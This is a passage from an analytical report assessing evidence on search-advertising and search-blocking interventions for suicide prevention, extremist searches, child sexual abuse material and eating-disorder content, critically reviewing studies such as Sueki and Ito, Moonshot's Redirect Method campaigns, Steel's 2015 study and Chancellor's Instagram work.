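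Sueki and Ito, in *Suicide Prevention Through Online Gatekeeping Using Search Advertising Techniques*, studied OVA's first six months. The advertisements appeared 356,745 times and drew 3,008 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.84%, although the paper gives 1.2%. About 5% of the clicks led to an email. Sueki and Ito analysed the correspondence of 139 people, 74% of whom expressed suicidal thoughts. Fifteen people said their mood had improved or they had postponed an attempt. Fourteen (10%) said they had sought help from someone new, which is about one known case for every 25,000 times the advertisements appeared.

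The study had no control group, so some of the 14 might have sought help anyway. The service may also have missed the people in most danger. Only 12% of its users were known to have attempted suicide, compared with about 60% in an earlier survey of an online forum for people at high risk. One reason may be that OVA did not accept people already receiving psychiatric treatment.

*The effects of the online gatekeeping using search-based advertising* (Ito, Sueki and Takahashi, 2021) measured users' suicidal thoughts at first contact and again later. A review, *Suicide Interventions in Spain and Japan*, reports that the study had 167 participants and that suicidal thoughts among high-risk users had decreased after about four weeks. This study had no control group either. People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, so some would have felt better a month later without counselling.

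Contact with users lets researchers check what a search means, whereas the Australian team had to infer risk from the keyword alone. In *Reflection of suicidal ideation in terms searched for by Japanese internet users*, Takahashi, Sueki and Ito obtained both the search words and a score for suicidal thoughts from 508 people who had come through the advertisements.

Japanese researchers have found that the advertisement with the most clicks does not always lead the most people to a counsellor. *Empathic vs. Informational Messaging in Search Ads for Suicide Prevention* describes a field study in Tokyo that advertised to people searching about problems such as addiction and domestic violence. Sympathetic headlines drew more clicks and led more people to a mental health self-check, but informational headlines were better at leading people to consultation services. An earlier experiment by Takahashi,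 Tsuchida and colleagues (2020) used searches about suicide itself. Headlines that directly urged people to get advice led to about 1.6 times as many presses of a helpline's call button as sympathetic ones.

Côté and Lane (2024), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, report on a Canadian campaign that aimed advertisements at searches about anxiety and depression. The advertisements were shown 72,713 times and received 9,576 clicks, but led to only 36 crisis chats. Most of the people who clicked may not have needed a crisis service, and the website also offered fact sheets and self-help tools.

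The steps required to reach a counsellor can put people off. Users of the Quebec site had to answer a series of screening questions before starting a chat. Few left at the questions about suicide, but of the 5,825 people who reached the last question, which asked for a first name or alias, only 2,711 answered it. Removing that question might have brought the service more users than a larger advertising budget would have.

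### Trials of what happens after the click

Onie's team has since tried to reach people who have never sought help. In a pilot in Indonesia, people who clicked on an advertisement answered questions about whether they had seen a professional or told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Onie and Larsen report that adjusting the advertisements towards the kinds of people who answered "no" multiplied the number of such people reached per day by 2.8. Of those who had never told anyone, 85% took a step such as calling a helpline, looking for a psychologist or opening WhatsApp to talk to a friend. Their abstract does not give the number of people on which the 85% is based, and some who opened WhatsApp may not have gone on to talk to anyone.

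A randomised trial was still running in Australia in April 2024. Its registration, ANZCTR's *Identifying and Reaching Individuals who have not sought Help for Suicide* (2023), covers both countries, sets a target of 800 participants and describes three versions of a pop-up:

- a message about common reasons for not seeking help, with buttons for contacting someone
- a general message encouraging people to seek help, with the same buttons
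- the general message without the buttons

Comparing the two general messages will show whether putting the buttons in the pop-up leads more people to use them. As in the earlier trial, every participant will already have clicked on an advertisement. The main outcome is again engagement, which includes watching a video or spending more than five minutes on the site. The registration lists no results.

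*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) already provides some evidence on messages about reasons for not seeking help. It reports a randomised trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test. Of these, 70% score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial tested a short intervention meant to overcome people's reasons for not calling, particularly among men and middle-aged people. OVA's advertisements had seldom reached either group, as 80% of the people who wrote were female and their average age was 24. According to Spahn and colleagues, the Dutch intervention did not significantly increase use of the helpline.

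## Redirecting people who search for extremist material

Campaigns against violent extremism buy search advertisements, as suicide charities do, but the people they want to reach are usually not looking for help and may resent the offer. The best-known approach is the Redirect Method, which shows people who search for extremist material an advertisement for videos that challenge it. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, and Moonshot, a London start-up, first tried it in 2016 on people searching for material from the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS). Moonshot has since used it in more than 39 countries, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method (TRM)*, an entry in a European collection of prevention practices.

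### How the method works

The first step is to draw up a list of keywords. For the pilot, researchers studied ISIS propaganda and interviewed former members and supporters to find words that sympathisers use but ordinary news readers don't. At a public event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016), Jigsaw's head of research, Yasmin Green, gave examples: respectful terms for the group and its leader, supporters' slogans, and the names of ISIS's own media outlets.

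Later campaigns tried to distinguish intent from curiosity. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* describes how an American campaign did this in 2019. A search for the title of a well-known racist novel did not trigger an advertisement, but a search for the title plus "PDF" did, because it suggested that the person wanted to read the book. The campaign used 17,134 keywords for white supremacism and 85,327 for Islamist extremism.

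Moonshot rates its keywords by risk. For a Canadian campaign, an outside consultant tested whether different raters gave the same keywords similar scores, and found that the system met the usual standards of social science. But raters can agree on a keyword's score even when the person searching for it is not at risk. A student writing an essay about the racist novel, for example, may also search for the PDF. Moonshot acknowledges that a Google search does not reveal a person's intent.

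The second step is the advertisement, which appears above the ordinary results and leaves them unchanged. In Canada, a search about preparing for a race war could bring up an advertisement that began "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?" and invited the searcher to find out more and decide.

A click leads to the third step, a YouTube playlist. The pilot used 116 existing videos from more than 83 creators, including imams, citizen journalists and people who had left ISIS. Moonshot's co-founder Vidhya Ramalingam said in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine* that authentic and credible content mattered more than a huge investment. Ross Frenett, the other co-founder, said at the Brookings event that it was surprisingly hard to make a coherent story out of videos that were never meant to go together.

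### The pilot

The advertisements ran in English and Arabic for eight weeks, from January to March 2016. The Intercept's *Google Program to Deradicalize Jihadis Will Be Used for Right-Wing American Extremists* (2016) gives the number of keywords as 1,700. Green reported that the campaign had reached 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video. That averages a little over a minute and a half per person.

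Frenett described a trade-off in the wording of the English advertisements. People tended to ignore those that looked dull or openly hostile to ISIS. The advertisements that did best hinted that a click might lead to ISIS material. Click-through rates ranged from under 1% to over 10%. One video was so ambiguous that a few viewers asked in the comments whether it was an advertisement for ISIS, and other viewers explained that it wasn't.

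Neither speaker claimed to have shown that the pilot changed anyone's plans. Green said Jigsaw could not measure how many people had wanted to join ISIS and then did not go. Frenett promised that the next phase would focus on behaviour, using randomised tests and comparing what people watched in groups that received the advertisements with what they watched in groups that did not.

### From argument to music and emotion

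The pilot's videos mostly answered ISIS's claims about its religious legitimacy, military strength and ability to govern. Frenett thought this approach missed much of what draws people to extremist groups, including loneliness, unemployment and poor mental health. In a small test during the pilot, Moonshot showed some searchers advertisements that asked whether they felt anxious, depressed or hopeless. In some instances, people searching for extreme ISIS content were three times as likely to click on these advertisements as the general population.

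A later American test found a smaller difference. Axios' *‘Redirecting’ extremists away from radical content* (2018) reported that people searching for extremist content were 48% more likely to click on an advertisement for mental health support. Both results are consistent with many of these searchers being in distress, but a click is weak evidence of a mental health problem, and people may click on an unexpected advertisement out of curiosity.

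In 2018 Moonshot and Jigsaw revised the method to match what people were looking for. Someone searching for extremist music, for example, would find other music. The new playlists also drew on gaming and literature, and many of the videos appealed to emotion and empathy. Moonshot hoped viewers would stay longer if the content did not differ sharply from what they had searched for.

The Canadian campaign gave some support to this idea. According to Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada* (2021), people watched the music playlists for an average of 104 seconds, longer than the 66-second average for all playlists. However, people who searched for far-right music clicked on only 69 of the 20,625 advertisements they saw (0.33%), compared with 1.44% for all far-right searches.

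Together, these two results give an estimate of total viewing time. If each click led to one view, and people searching for music watched the music playlists, a thousand showings for music searches produced about six minutes of viewing, compared with an average of about 16 minutes for far-right searches. Music held the attention of the few people who clicked, but it did not increase the total time that searchers spent on alternative videos.

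### Clicks and viewing times

In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published an evaluation of the method's use in North America. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* summarises the results. The click-through rate was 3.2% for jihadist searches and 2.2% for far-right ones. Average viewing time ranged from 10 to 59 seconds across playlists. RAND could not determine whether the videos had changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

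RAND compared the click-through rates with an industry average of 3.2%, which made the jihadist campaign typical and the far-right one below average. Axios reported that Moonshot's strategy had "worked" on 1,300 people out of 56,000 attempts, probably meaning that they clicked, and called this 20% better than the average Google advertisement. The rate is 2.3%, so Axios's average must have been about 1.9%. The same rate is more than a quarter below RAND's average.

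Neither benchmark is much help in judging whether the advertisements prevent violence. Most advertisers want to sell something to people who are already interested, whereas Redirect advertisements are meant to interest people in something they may oppose. A low rate could therefore be a good result, and a high one could mean that the keywords were reaching people who were never at risk.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism and other hatred, ran the 2019 campaign with Moonshot in every US county from May to November. ADL's *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism* reports that ads were shown 179,684 times for white supremacist searches and clicked 4,295 times, a rate of 2.4%. These searchers watched 5,509 minutes of video, or about 77 seconds per click. The Islamist part of the campaign was much smaller, with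 just over 500 clicks and 534 minutes of video watched.

During the campaign, a gunman who had published a white nationalist manifesto shot and killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas. The advertisements were then shown 104% more often for white supremacist searches, and clicks on them rose by 59%. ADL suggests that the advertisements may have countered some of the attacker's influence. The Washington Institute goes further, claiming that demand for opposing content grew more than demand for extremist content, based on a 224% rise in viewing of one playlist.

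The overall figures do not support the stronger claim. Clicks grew more slowly than showings, so the click-through rate fell by about 22%. One likely reason is that news of the attack brought in people who wanted to understand it and had no interest in the videos. In that case, neither the rise in searches nor the fall in the click-through rate is strong evidence about people at risk.

### The Canadian funnel

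Moonshot's Canadian campaign ran from February 2019 to March 2020, with government funding. It used more than 72,000 keywords in English, French and Arabic. The published totals make it possible to follow the campaign from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Total | Relation to the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement shown | 171,382 times | |
| Clicks | 2,583 | 1.5% of showings |
| Video views | 3,960 | 1.5 views per click |
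| Time watched | 58 hours | 53 seconds per view |

The 2,583 clicks from 171,382 showings give a click-through rate of 1.5%. Elsewhere Moonshot gives an overall average of 1.7%, which would require about 2,900 clicks. The report's separate totals for far-right searches (2,234 clicks from 155,589 showings) and jihadist searches (349 from 15,793) are consistent with the lower figure. Moonshot may have reached 1.7% by averaging the rates for different categories of search without weighting them by size.

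The difference is small, and the wording of the conclusions matters more. Moonshot writes that it "safeguarded hundreds of thousands of searches", which counts every search that brought up an advertisement. In more than 98% of those searches, the person did not click on it. The ordinary results still appeared, so those searches were no safer unless merely seeing the advertisement had an effect.

Click-through rates varied widely. People looking for information about far-right groups clicked 4.1% of the time. Moonshot interprets this as a sign that people who want to learn about or join these groups are more open to alternatives. It could also mean that this category included more people who were just curious, such as those who had read about a group in the news. Arabic-language searches had the highest rate, at 8.1%, but this is based on only 99 clicks.

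Moonshot also tested more specific advertisements and playlists, including some for particular conspiracy theories, but they did not increase viewing by a statistically significant amount. Adding keywords increased showings and clicks more than any other change. However, a longer keyword list can also bring in more harmless searches, so the larger campaign was not necessarily better at reaching people at risk.

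### Referral to people

Some later programmes have sent searchers to organisations whose staff could talk to them, as suicide prevention campaigns do, because a video cannot respond to the person watching it. They also have a clearer outcome to count, since asking for support takes more commitment than watching a video for a minute.

Facebook began such a programme with Life After Hate in the United States in May 2019 and with Exit Australia that September, according to Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme*. Former extremists founded both organisations. When people searched Facebook for one of 191 keywords, a number given by Gizmodo Australia, Facebook showed them a message with a link to the local organisation. Staff at Exit Australia usually talked to people online before suggesting a phone call, its founder explained in *Former extremist teams up with Facebook*.

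*Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* describes a similar pilot that Moonshot later ran through Google. For six months between April 2021 and March 2022, Moonshot advertised free-standing support services to people viewing violent far-right or "incel" content. (Incels, or involuntary celibates, are men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships, and some of them promote violence against women.) People who responded could talk anonymously to a therapist or social worker and get help with work or addiction.

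The table shows how many people reached each stage. The Facebook figures come from Social Media Today, which took them from Moonshot's evaluation.

| Stage | Facebook, November 2019 to March 2020 | Ontario and Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Searches or showings | 57,523 searches | 44,508 showings |
| Clicks or website visitors | 2,288 (4.0%) | 786 (1.8%) |
| People who asked for support | 25 (1.1% of clicks) | 22 (2.8% of visitors) |
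| People who registered and stayed for months | – | 4 (18% of those who asked) |

About one Facebook search in 2,300 led to a request for support. In Canada, it took about 2,000 showings to produce one conversation and 11,000 to produce one registered client who stayed for several months. The count of four registered clients leaves out people who received online counselling without registering, so it understates the help people received.

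Only 39 of the 786 Canadian visitors had used high-risk keywords on Google, and another 26 had been watching influential incel channels on YouTube. The staff confirmed that some of the people who contacted them held extremist views, but did not consider everyone to be at high risk. Loneliness was the most common complaint. At least one person described violent impulses and later found what Moonshot calls hopeful alternatives for the future.

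Supporting a few clients could do a great deal of good if one of them would otherwise have carried out an attack, but such clients are rare. If one registered client in 1,000 would have carried out a serious attack, and support prevented half of these attacks, preventing one would take 2,000 clients, or about 22 million showings at the Canadian rate. The earlier national campaign had 171,382 showings in 13 months. Under these assumptions, most of the benefit would have to come from helping lonely or distressed people and from preventing less serious harm.

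The services also had little room for more clients. Of the people who made contact, 64% did so in the evening or at the weekend, and more than 80% in the last two months of the campaign. Staff at the Ontario service said they could not have supported their 15 clients if all of them had texted on the same day. They also warned that a person's motivation to change might not last a week. People whom an advertisement sends to a waiting list might therefore no longer be willing to talk when their turn comes.

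Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Canada Centre for Community Engagement and Prevention of Violence*, which covers the years up to 2025–26, examined the government centre whose fund had paid for both Canadian campaigns. The seven frontline services that the centre supports had 362 clients in 2024–25, most of them under 25, and reported large increases in demand. Moonshot's advertising data cannot show how many of the youngest people it reached, because the lowest age group in its published figures starts at 18.

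The evaluation does not assess the Redirect Method, and the department had too little outcome data to judge the long-term results of the projects it funded. It does describe training as another way of finding people at risk. After a session in Halifax, a school employee recognised the warning signs in a student's online manifesto about a school shooting, and the police made an arrest. One case cannot show that training works better than advertising, but a teacher or colleague knows far more about a person than an advertiser can learn from a search keyword.

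### The case for leaving the results alone

Removing extremist material does not stop people from wanting it. They can look for copies or move to another service, and those who keep searching may be the most committed. A search advertisement can reach them while they search, including those who would never choose to read criticism of an extremist group. Green described a British girl who had tried to join ISIS at 13. The girl said she had seen none of the reports about ISIS's atrocities because "I just looked at the stuff I like."

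Green presented the method as a way to give people better information. Young Iraqi men who had joined ISIS told her that they had expected to fight for their rights, and that the group had taken their passports and phones when they arrived. Accurate information might have changed their minds, but it would be less useful to someone who joins mainly to belong, so Frenett wanted to offer other kinds of help.

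Mistakes also do less harm with this method than with blocking. A student or journalist who is wrongly flagged sees one unwanted advertisement but can still reach the material they need, which a block would withhold. Because the results remain available, the advertisement should drive few searchers elsewhere.

However, leaving the search results in place limits the possible benefit. The Washington Institute's account describes the 6,000 minutes of viewing in the ADL campaign as time that people could have spent on extremist content. But viewers could also have watched for a minute, gone back and opened the extremist page they wanted. In the formula for harm averted, s may be close to zero, but so may D, the harmful activity that the measure stops.

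Platforms that run their own redirection can also change the search results. YouTube built features of the method into its own service, according to its blog. When Facebook extended its programme to the United Kingdom and Pakistan in February 2022, a link to support replaced the top search result, according to Police Professional's *Facebook to redirect users away from extremist searches* (2022). Replacing a result is more forceful than placing an advertisement above unchanged results, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

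### Effects on beliefs and behaviour

The broadest evidence on counter-messages comes from Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*. They found 30 reports on 25 campaigns that had run in public, mostly on social media. They rated 21 of the reports as low quality, eight as moderate and one as high. In 14 reports, the conclusions went beyond the results or did not fit them.

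Only three of the 30 studies directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two found no significant difference, including the one high-quality study, Bilali's field experiment in West Africa. In the third, a randomised trial in the Middle East and North Africa by Bélanger and colleagues, some attitudes improved and others got worse. None of the studies was designed to measure behaviour.

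The review does not include the Redirect evaluations, so it is evidence only about the messages, not about this way of delivering them. The Redirect Method should be better targeted than several of the reviewed campaigns, which seem to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence, because keywords can exclude at least some of these people. But better targeting is of little use if the videos don't persuade the people who see them.

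Some videos could make matters worse. In the trial by Bélanger and colleagues, one group that saw counter-messages resisted challenges to their beliefs more than the control group did, while another resisted them less. People may also watch to mock or argue. In the ISIS pilot, Frenett noted that viewers who gave a video a thumbs-down often watched it to the end and went on to the next one. He saw this as the start of a conversation. The Washington Institute was more cautious about the ADL campaign, saying that some of the viewing could have been "hate watching".

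Showing the videos on YouTube creates another risk. Schmitt and colleagues, whose work is in the review, found that counter-messages there tend to share topics and keywords with extremist videos, so a viewer of one could easily come across the other. A campaign can check every video in its own playlist, but it has less control over what a viewer watches afterwards. It also relies on videos made by other people, and one made for a different audience may confuse or offend someone who arrives from an extremist search.

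The people who run these campaigns have also done most of the evaluation. According to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's entry, Moonshot evaluates every deployment itself, using figures such as showings, clicks and viewing time, and the practice had not been peer reviewed. ADL reported on a campaign it had helped run. Facebook hired Moonshot to evaluate a programme built on Moonshot's own idea, and Gizmodo Australia reported that the company declared it a success.

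The counts may still be accurate. Moonshot published its disappointing result on tailoring, and its Canadian figures are detailed enough for others to check. The choice of measures is a greater problem, because a company that sells campaigns has good reason to improve its click-through rate but less reason to pay for a trial that might find no effect on beliefs.

Facebook has run a more informative test. In *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*, Saltman, Kooti and Vockery (2023) used A/B testing to study how counter-messages affected people who had engaged with Islamist extremist content. A/B testing compares randomly chosen groups of users who see different things. They wanted to measure changes in behaviour and sentiment as well as reach and clicks. The test did not cover the search referrals to Life After Hate and Exit Australia, which they treat as a separate model.

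Google could do the same for search by withholding the advertisements from a random share of eligible searchers and comparing how often each group searches for extremist material again. The low click-through rate would make any effect hard to detect. Suppose that 40% of people normally search again and that 1.5% click on the advertisement. If the people who click are otherwise as likely as the rest to search again, the share who do so would fall only to 39.4%, even if everyone who clicked stopped. A trial would need more than 100,000 searchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

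If the videos stopped only one in ten of the people who clicked and would otherwise have searched again, the trial would need about 10 million people in each group. That is far more than a campaign like the Canadian one could supply, and even Google might struggle to find so many. A smaller trial could randomise people after they click, showing some the counter-messages and others unrelated videos. This would test the videos on the people who watch them, but it would not measure the effect of the advertisement.

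### Disguised advertisements and trust

The advertisements attract clicks partly by concealing their purpose. Playlists in the campaign RAND evaluated had titles such as "The Truth About Jihad", which a recruiter could also have used. Supporters can reply that the disguise is mild, since viewers discover the message within seconds and can leave. They can add that, in Frenett's experience, openly critical advertisements drew few clicks. If so, a fully open campaign would miss many of the people it most wants to reach.

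But a person who feels tricked may trust the next offer of help less. When Moonshot revised the method, it tried to avoid "bait-and-switch" advertising by making the videos resemble what the person had searched for. This reduces the surprise but does not reveal who is behind the videos. The sample advertisement in Moonshot's Canadian report gives YouTube's address and names no sponsor, although the Canadian government was paying for the campaign.

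Hidden sponsorship has damaged other campaigns. In five of the studies that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, viewers expressed anger or distrust towards the sponsors or channels, and some suspected anti-Islamic propaganda. An evaluation of one campaign in the Middle East concluded that suspicion about its origins might be impossible to overcome. Two of the studies recommended that sponsors identify themselves.

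Richard Stengel, then responsible for public diplomacy at the US State Department, told the Brookings audience that the government was not the best messenger for its message, and that technology companies did not want to be associated with the government. Governments therefore have a practical reason to work through others. Because searchers cannot tell who chose the keywords and videos, the public also has reason to ask.

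The range of subjects makes this question more important. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's entry lists terrorism, child abuse, disinformation and irregular migration among the subjects for which Moonshot offers the method. Most people would accept a discreet attempt to keep a teenager out of ISIS, but they might object if a government used the same technique to influence people looking up how to migrate.

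The campaigns also collect information about searches. Moonshot says that its data are anonymous and that it selects people only by what they do online, not by age, race or location. However, its Canadian report ranks neighbourhoods by number of extremist searches and in one case attributes all eight searches for a document to a single postal area. These figures do not identify anyone, but residents could reasonably object to a public ranking based on so few searches, some of which may have come from researchers or journalists.

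Referral programmes have less need for disguise. The Ontario and Quebec advertisements and websites told people that they could talk confidentially and without judgement. Staff at the Quebec service thought this openness was one reason clients were willing to discuss their distress, because it made clear that the service was not equivalent to the emergency number. Facebook's message also offered help openly, and its click-through rate of 4.0% was higher than the overall rates in the ADL and Canadian video campaigns. The comparison is not a fair test of openness, because Facebook controlled the whole page and could give the message a better position. Still, the rate shows that an open offer can attract clicks from people searching for extremist groups.

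## Blocking search terms for child abuse material and eating-disorder posts

Search engines have not generally blocked searches about suicide or extremism outright, so evidence on the effects of blocking has to come from other subjects. In 2012 Instagram began restricting searches for tags that promote eating disorders, and in 2013 Google and Microsoft stopped returning child sexual abuse material for a long list of searches. The best-known studies of the two cases reached opposite conclusions about whether blocking works.

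### The 2013 search blocks

The search blocks followed a speech by David Cameron, then the British prime minister. In *The internet and pornography* (2013), he asked search companies to return no results for a blacklist of terms that only someone looking for abuse images would use. For ambiguous searches, he wanted search engines to redirect people by suggesting innocent things they might have meant, such as sex education. Search engines already did some filtering, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that works to remove CSAM, was supplying them with a list of 446 terms.

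The companies announced their changes on 18 November 2013. According to the UK government's *Internet safety summit at Downing Street*, Google had removed CSAM and links leading to it from the results of 100,000 searches worldwide. This was narrower than the empty page Cameron had asked for. For 13,000 terms, Google also showed warnings that described the consequences of looking for CSAM and pointed to charities that could help. Microsoft made similar changes to Bing. Both companies stopped their search boxes from suggesting searches that led to CSAM, and Microsoft (2013) said Bing would use its suggestions to lead people away from it.

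In The Christian Science Monitor's *Google, Microsoft announce steps to block child porn. Will they succeed?*, Google spokesman Peter Barron said the company treated child sexual abuse material as "a case apart" because it was illegal everywhere. That was not quite true, since Russia at the time banned making and distributing such material but not possessing it.

Civil-liberties groups expected the practice to spread. In *Search Engines Pushed To Inefficient Internet Filtering* (2013), EDRi asked whether the companies would disclose what they filtered and whether they would extend filtering to other topics. The companies added few topics over the next decade, and Jussim and colleagues still found plenty of harmful self-injury material in 2023. This has begun to change for British children. According to a UK government memorandum, codes in force since April 2025 aim to prevent children from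 accessing suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder content at all.

The blocks on CSAM also had gaps. IICSA's *The Internet Investigation Report*, from a British public inquiry into child sexual abuse, describes a 2018 or 2019 press article alleging that Bing returned indecent images of children and suggested searches that led to more. Microsoft concluded that the images returned for the searches in question showed adults, but changed Bing anyway.

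### The 67% fall in searches

*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) found that searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) fell by 67% in a year. Steel compiled 72 English search terms, keeping only those for which at least three quarters of the related searches clearly concerned CSAM. He tracked their popularity from January 2011 to August 2014 using Google Trends, a public tool. Searches for adult pornography, which he tracked with another 100 terms, stayed level, so a general change in Google's data or in searches for sexual material is unlikely to explain the fall.

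The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Steel credits both Google and Microsoft, but his figures over time come only from Google. Google Trends gives relative popularity instead of counts, and it shows a term as zero when few people search for it, which can exaggerate a decline. Steel also put the terms on a common scale before averaging them, so a rare term counted as much as a common one. The Irish Times' *Child sexual abuse searches cut by Google changes* reported a larger, five-fold reduction (80%) but did not explain how it was measured.

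The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the blocks caused the fall.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Newspapers reveal large-scale US surveillance of internet services |
| July | Searches for CSAM on Google begin to fall |
| 22 July | Cameron demands blocks and says that a deterrence campaign is already running |
| About August to November | Google has more than 200 people working on new blocking technology |
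| 18 November | Google and Microsoft announce the blocks and warnings |

The introduction to Steel's paper dates the new controls to mid-2013. But the UK government's *PM hosts internet safety summit* says that in July blacklisted terms could still lead to illegal material, and The Next Web's *Google and Microsoft take steps to block Internet search results* (2013) puts Google's work in the three months before the announcement. Microsoft's Bing was already showing warnings in the UK and some other countries, according to Search Engine Land's *Google, Microsoft agree to block child sexual abuse material from search results*, but those warnings cannot easily explain a fall on Google.

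Something else must therefore have started the decline. One candidate is the deterrence campaign that Cameron said involved Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. He refused to describe it in case that made it less effective. The government later said that a Google campaign had reduced attempts to find illegal material by 20%, again without giving a method. If that figure is comparable with Steel's, the campaign accounts for less than a third of the fall. Cameron's speech also made international headlines and may have frightened people who were searching for CSAM.

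The surveillance revelations could have had the same effect. In Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, the economist Catherine Tucker describes a study of 282 search terms. After the leaks, American searches for the terms that raters thought could get a person into trouble with the government fell by about 5%. That is far less than 67%, but someone looking for illegal images has much more to fear from surveillance than the average person typing a sensitive word.

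The November changes may well have deepened the fall, but they could have done so without deterring anyone. Once the search box stopped suggesting CSAM-related searches, fewer of these searches would have come from people following a suggestion. Someone whose first search returned nothing illegal would also have had less reason to refine it. And if some people switched to terms outside Steel's list of 72, the switch would have appeared as part of the fall. He notes that the vocabulary changes quickly, and that about a fifth of the most popular terms differed between 2009 and 2014.

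Steel concludes that the blocking efforts had a "rapid and significant impact", though he accepts that he cannot attribute the fall to a single event. His evidence supports the more modest claim that searches for these terms fell sharply on Google during a year of threats, publicity and new controls, and that the blocks probably contributed to the later part of the fall. Google planned to extend its changes to 159 languages over six months, so researchers may have been able to run a stronger test by comparing searches in languages that received the changes early with searches in languages that did not yet have them.

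### What Yandex shows about displacement

To see whether people had moved to another search engine, Steel checked searches for the same terms on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar blocks. The Yandex figures, which began in August 2012, showed neither a fall nor a rise after July 2013.

These searches did not rise on Yandex, which is fairly good evidence that few people moved there from Google. Yandex was much smaller, so even a little displacement should have been visible. If Google had been handling ten times as many of these searches as Yandex, and only 5% of the searches Google lost had moved to Yandex, the volume there would have grown by about a third (0.67 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.335). The true ratio is unknown because Google published only relative figures.

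Some Americans did use Yandex to look for CSAM. The terms on Steel's list made up 33 times as large a share of Yandex searches from the United States as of all Yandex searches. Part of this gap reflects language, because the terms were in English and most people used Yandex in Russian. But the ratio for English adult pornography terms was only 2.4. Since the volume of these CSAM searches did not grow after the blocks, Steel infers that these people had found Yandex earlier.

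The comparison covers only one possible destination, Yandex. Steel acknowledges that people may have moved to file-sharing networks or to sites that hide their visitors' identities, but he had no data on either. Weare and Ost (2013) report that Jim Gamble, a former head of the British police centre for child protection online, argued that offenders did not use ordinary search engines in the first place. In the formula for harm averted, the part of s that represents movement to Yandex is probably small, but the rest is unknown.

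Yandex is also a weak control group for the effect of the blocks, because most of its users lived in a country with different laws and had less reason to worry about a British prime minister's speech. The comparison cannot rule out the surveillance explanation either, since fear of American agencies would have reduced searches on Google but not on a Russian search engine.

These blocks probably work best on people who are not yet determined to find the material. The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter*, written when the companies announced the changes, called the filters a hurdle that would keep people from drifting into illegal material but would not stop anyone set on finding it. How much the filters achieve depends on how people start viewing CSAM. Steel saw little evidence that anyone comes across it by accident. Umbach and colleagues cite research in which most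 people who admitted viewing it said they first did so by accident on the open web. Offenders have an obvious motive to say this, but if even some of them are telling the truth, removing CSAM from ordinary search results could prevent some people from starting.

Many people still make these searches on Google. An average of 20 million searches a month triggered Google's warning from August 2024 to January 2025, shortly before the company rewrote it. That figure includes false positives and cannot be compared with Steel's percentages. Google now relies mainly on software trained to recognise what a user is looking for, supplemented by lists of terms, so it should catch more rewordings than a fixed blacklist would.

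### Instagram's restrictions on eating-disorder tags

Instagram users add tags to their posts so that others can find them. By May 2012, after critical press coverage, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest had announced plans to reduce content that promotes eating disorders. Instagram made some tags for this content unsearchable and added friction to others by putting a warning in front of them.

In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what happened after Instagram restricted certain tags. People began altering the spellings of the restricted tags, and the altered spellings grew more elaborate over time. Posts with altered tags drew 15% to 30% more engagement, such as likes and comments. They also contained more about self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts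 than posts in the wider eating-disorder community.

Instagram's search box may have helped the new spellings spread, because it showed terms similar to the one typed. Someone who entered a restricted tag could find unrestricted versions of it. A company can fix this without giving up blocking, just as Google and Microsoft removed suggestions that led to CSAM.

The study does not establish that banning words makes the problem worse, although that claim appears in the full title of Georgia Tech's announcement of it, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). The study had no comparison group of similar tags that Instagram had left alone, so it cannot show how the community would have developed without the restrictions. People who learned an altered spelling were probably more committed, and perhaps more unwell, than those who did not, so their posts could have been more extreme and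 more popular under any tag.

The share of activity that moved is also missing. If engagement is a rough measure of harm, h in the formula for harm averted is between 1.15 and 1.30, and the restrictions would have done net damage only if more than 77% to 87% of the activity had moved to the new tags. The threshold would be lower if the more severe content made each post more harmful. But the data consist of posts, and most people who search for a tag don't post, so the study would miss a teenager who typed an ordinary word, found nothing and gave up.

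A follow-up study, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), used more than two million posts from the same community to measure how far each spelling had moved from the original. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme spellings when they joined. Those who did so tended to stay active for longer, and posts with more heavily altered tags received more likes. Besides helping users avoid restrictions, the spellings may have strengthened ties within the group by serving as a sign of membership. People who were already more involved may also have been the ones who chose them.

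A company that blocked the new spellings one by one would therefore always lag behind the people inventing them. Chancellor proposed redirection instead. Instagram could let people search for the tags but first send them to a page with links to help, and it could suggest recovery terms in the search box. The community would then keep using words that the company can recognise. But people could still find the harmful posts, and the study did not test whether they would use the links.

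### Limits of the comparison with suicide

Searches about suicide share some of the features that let people get around these blocks, since they are easy to reword and some people already use code words. A block on obvious phrases would mainly affect people who don't know the code words. As with CSAM, it might keep some of them from coming across dangerous material for the first time.

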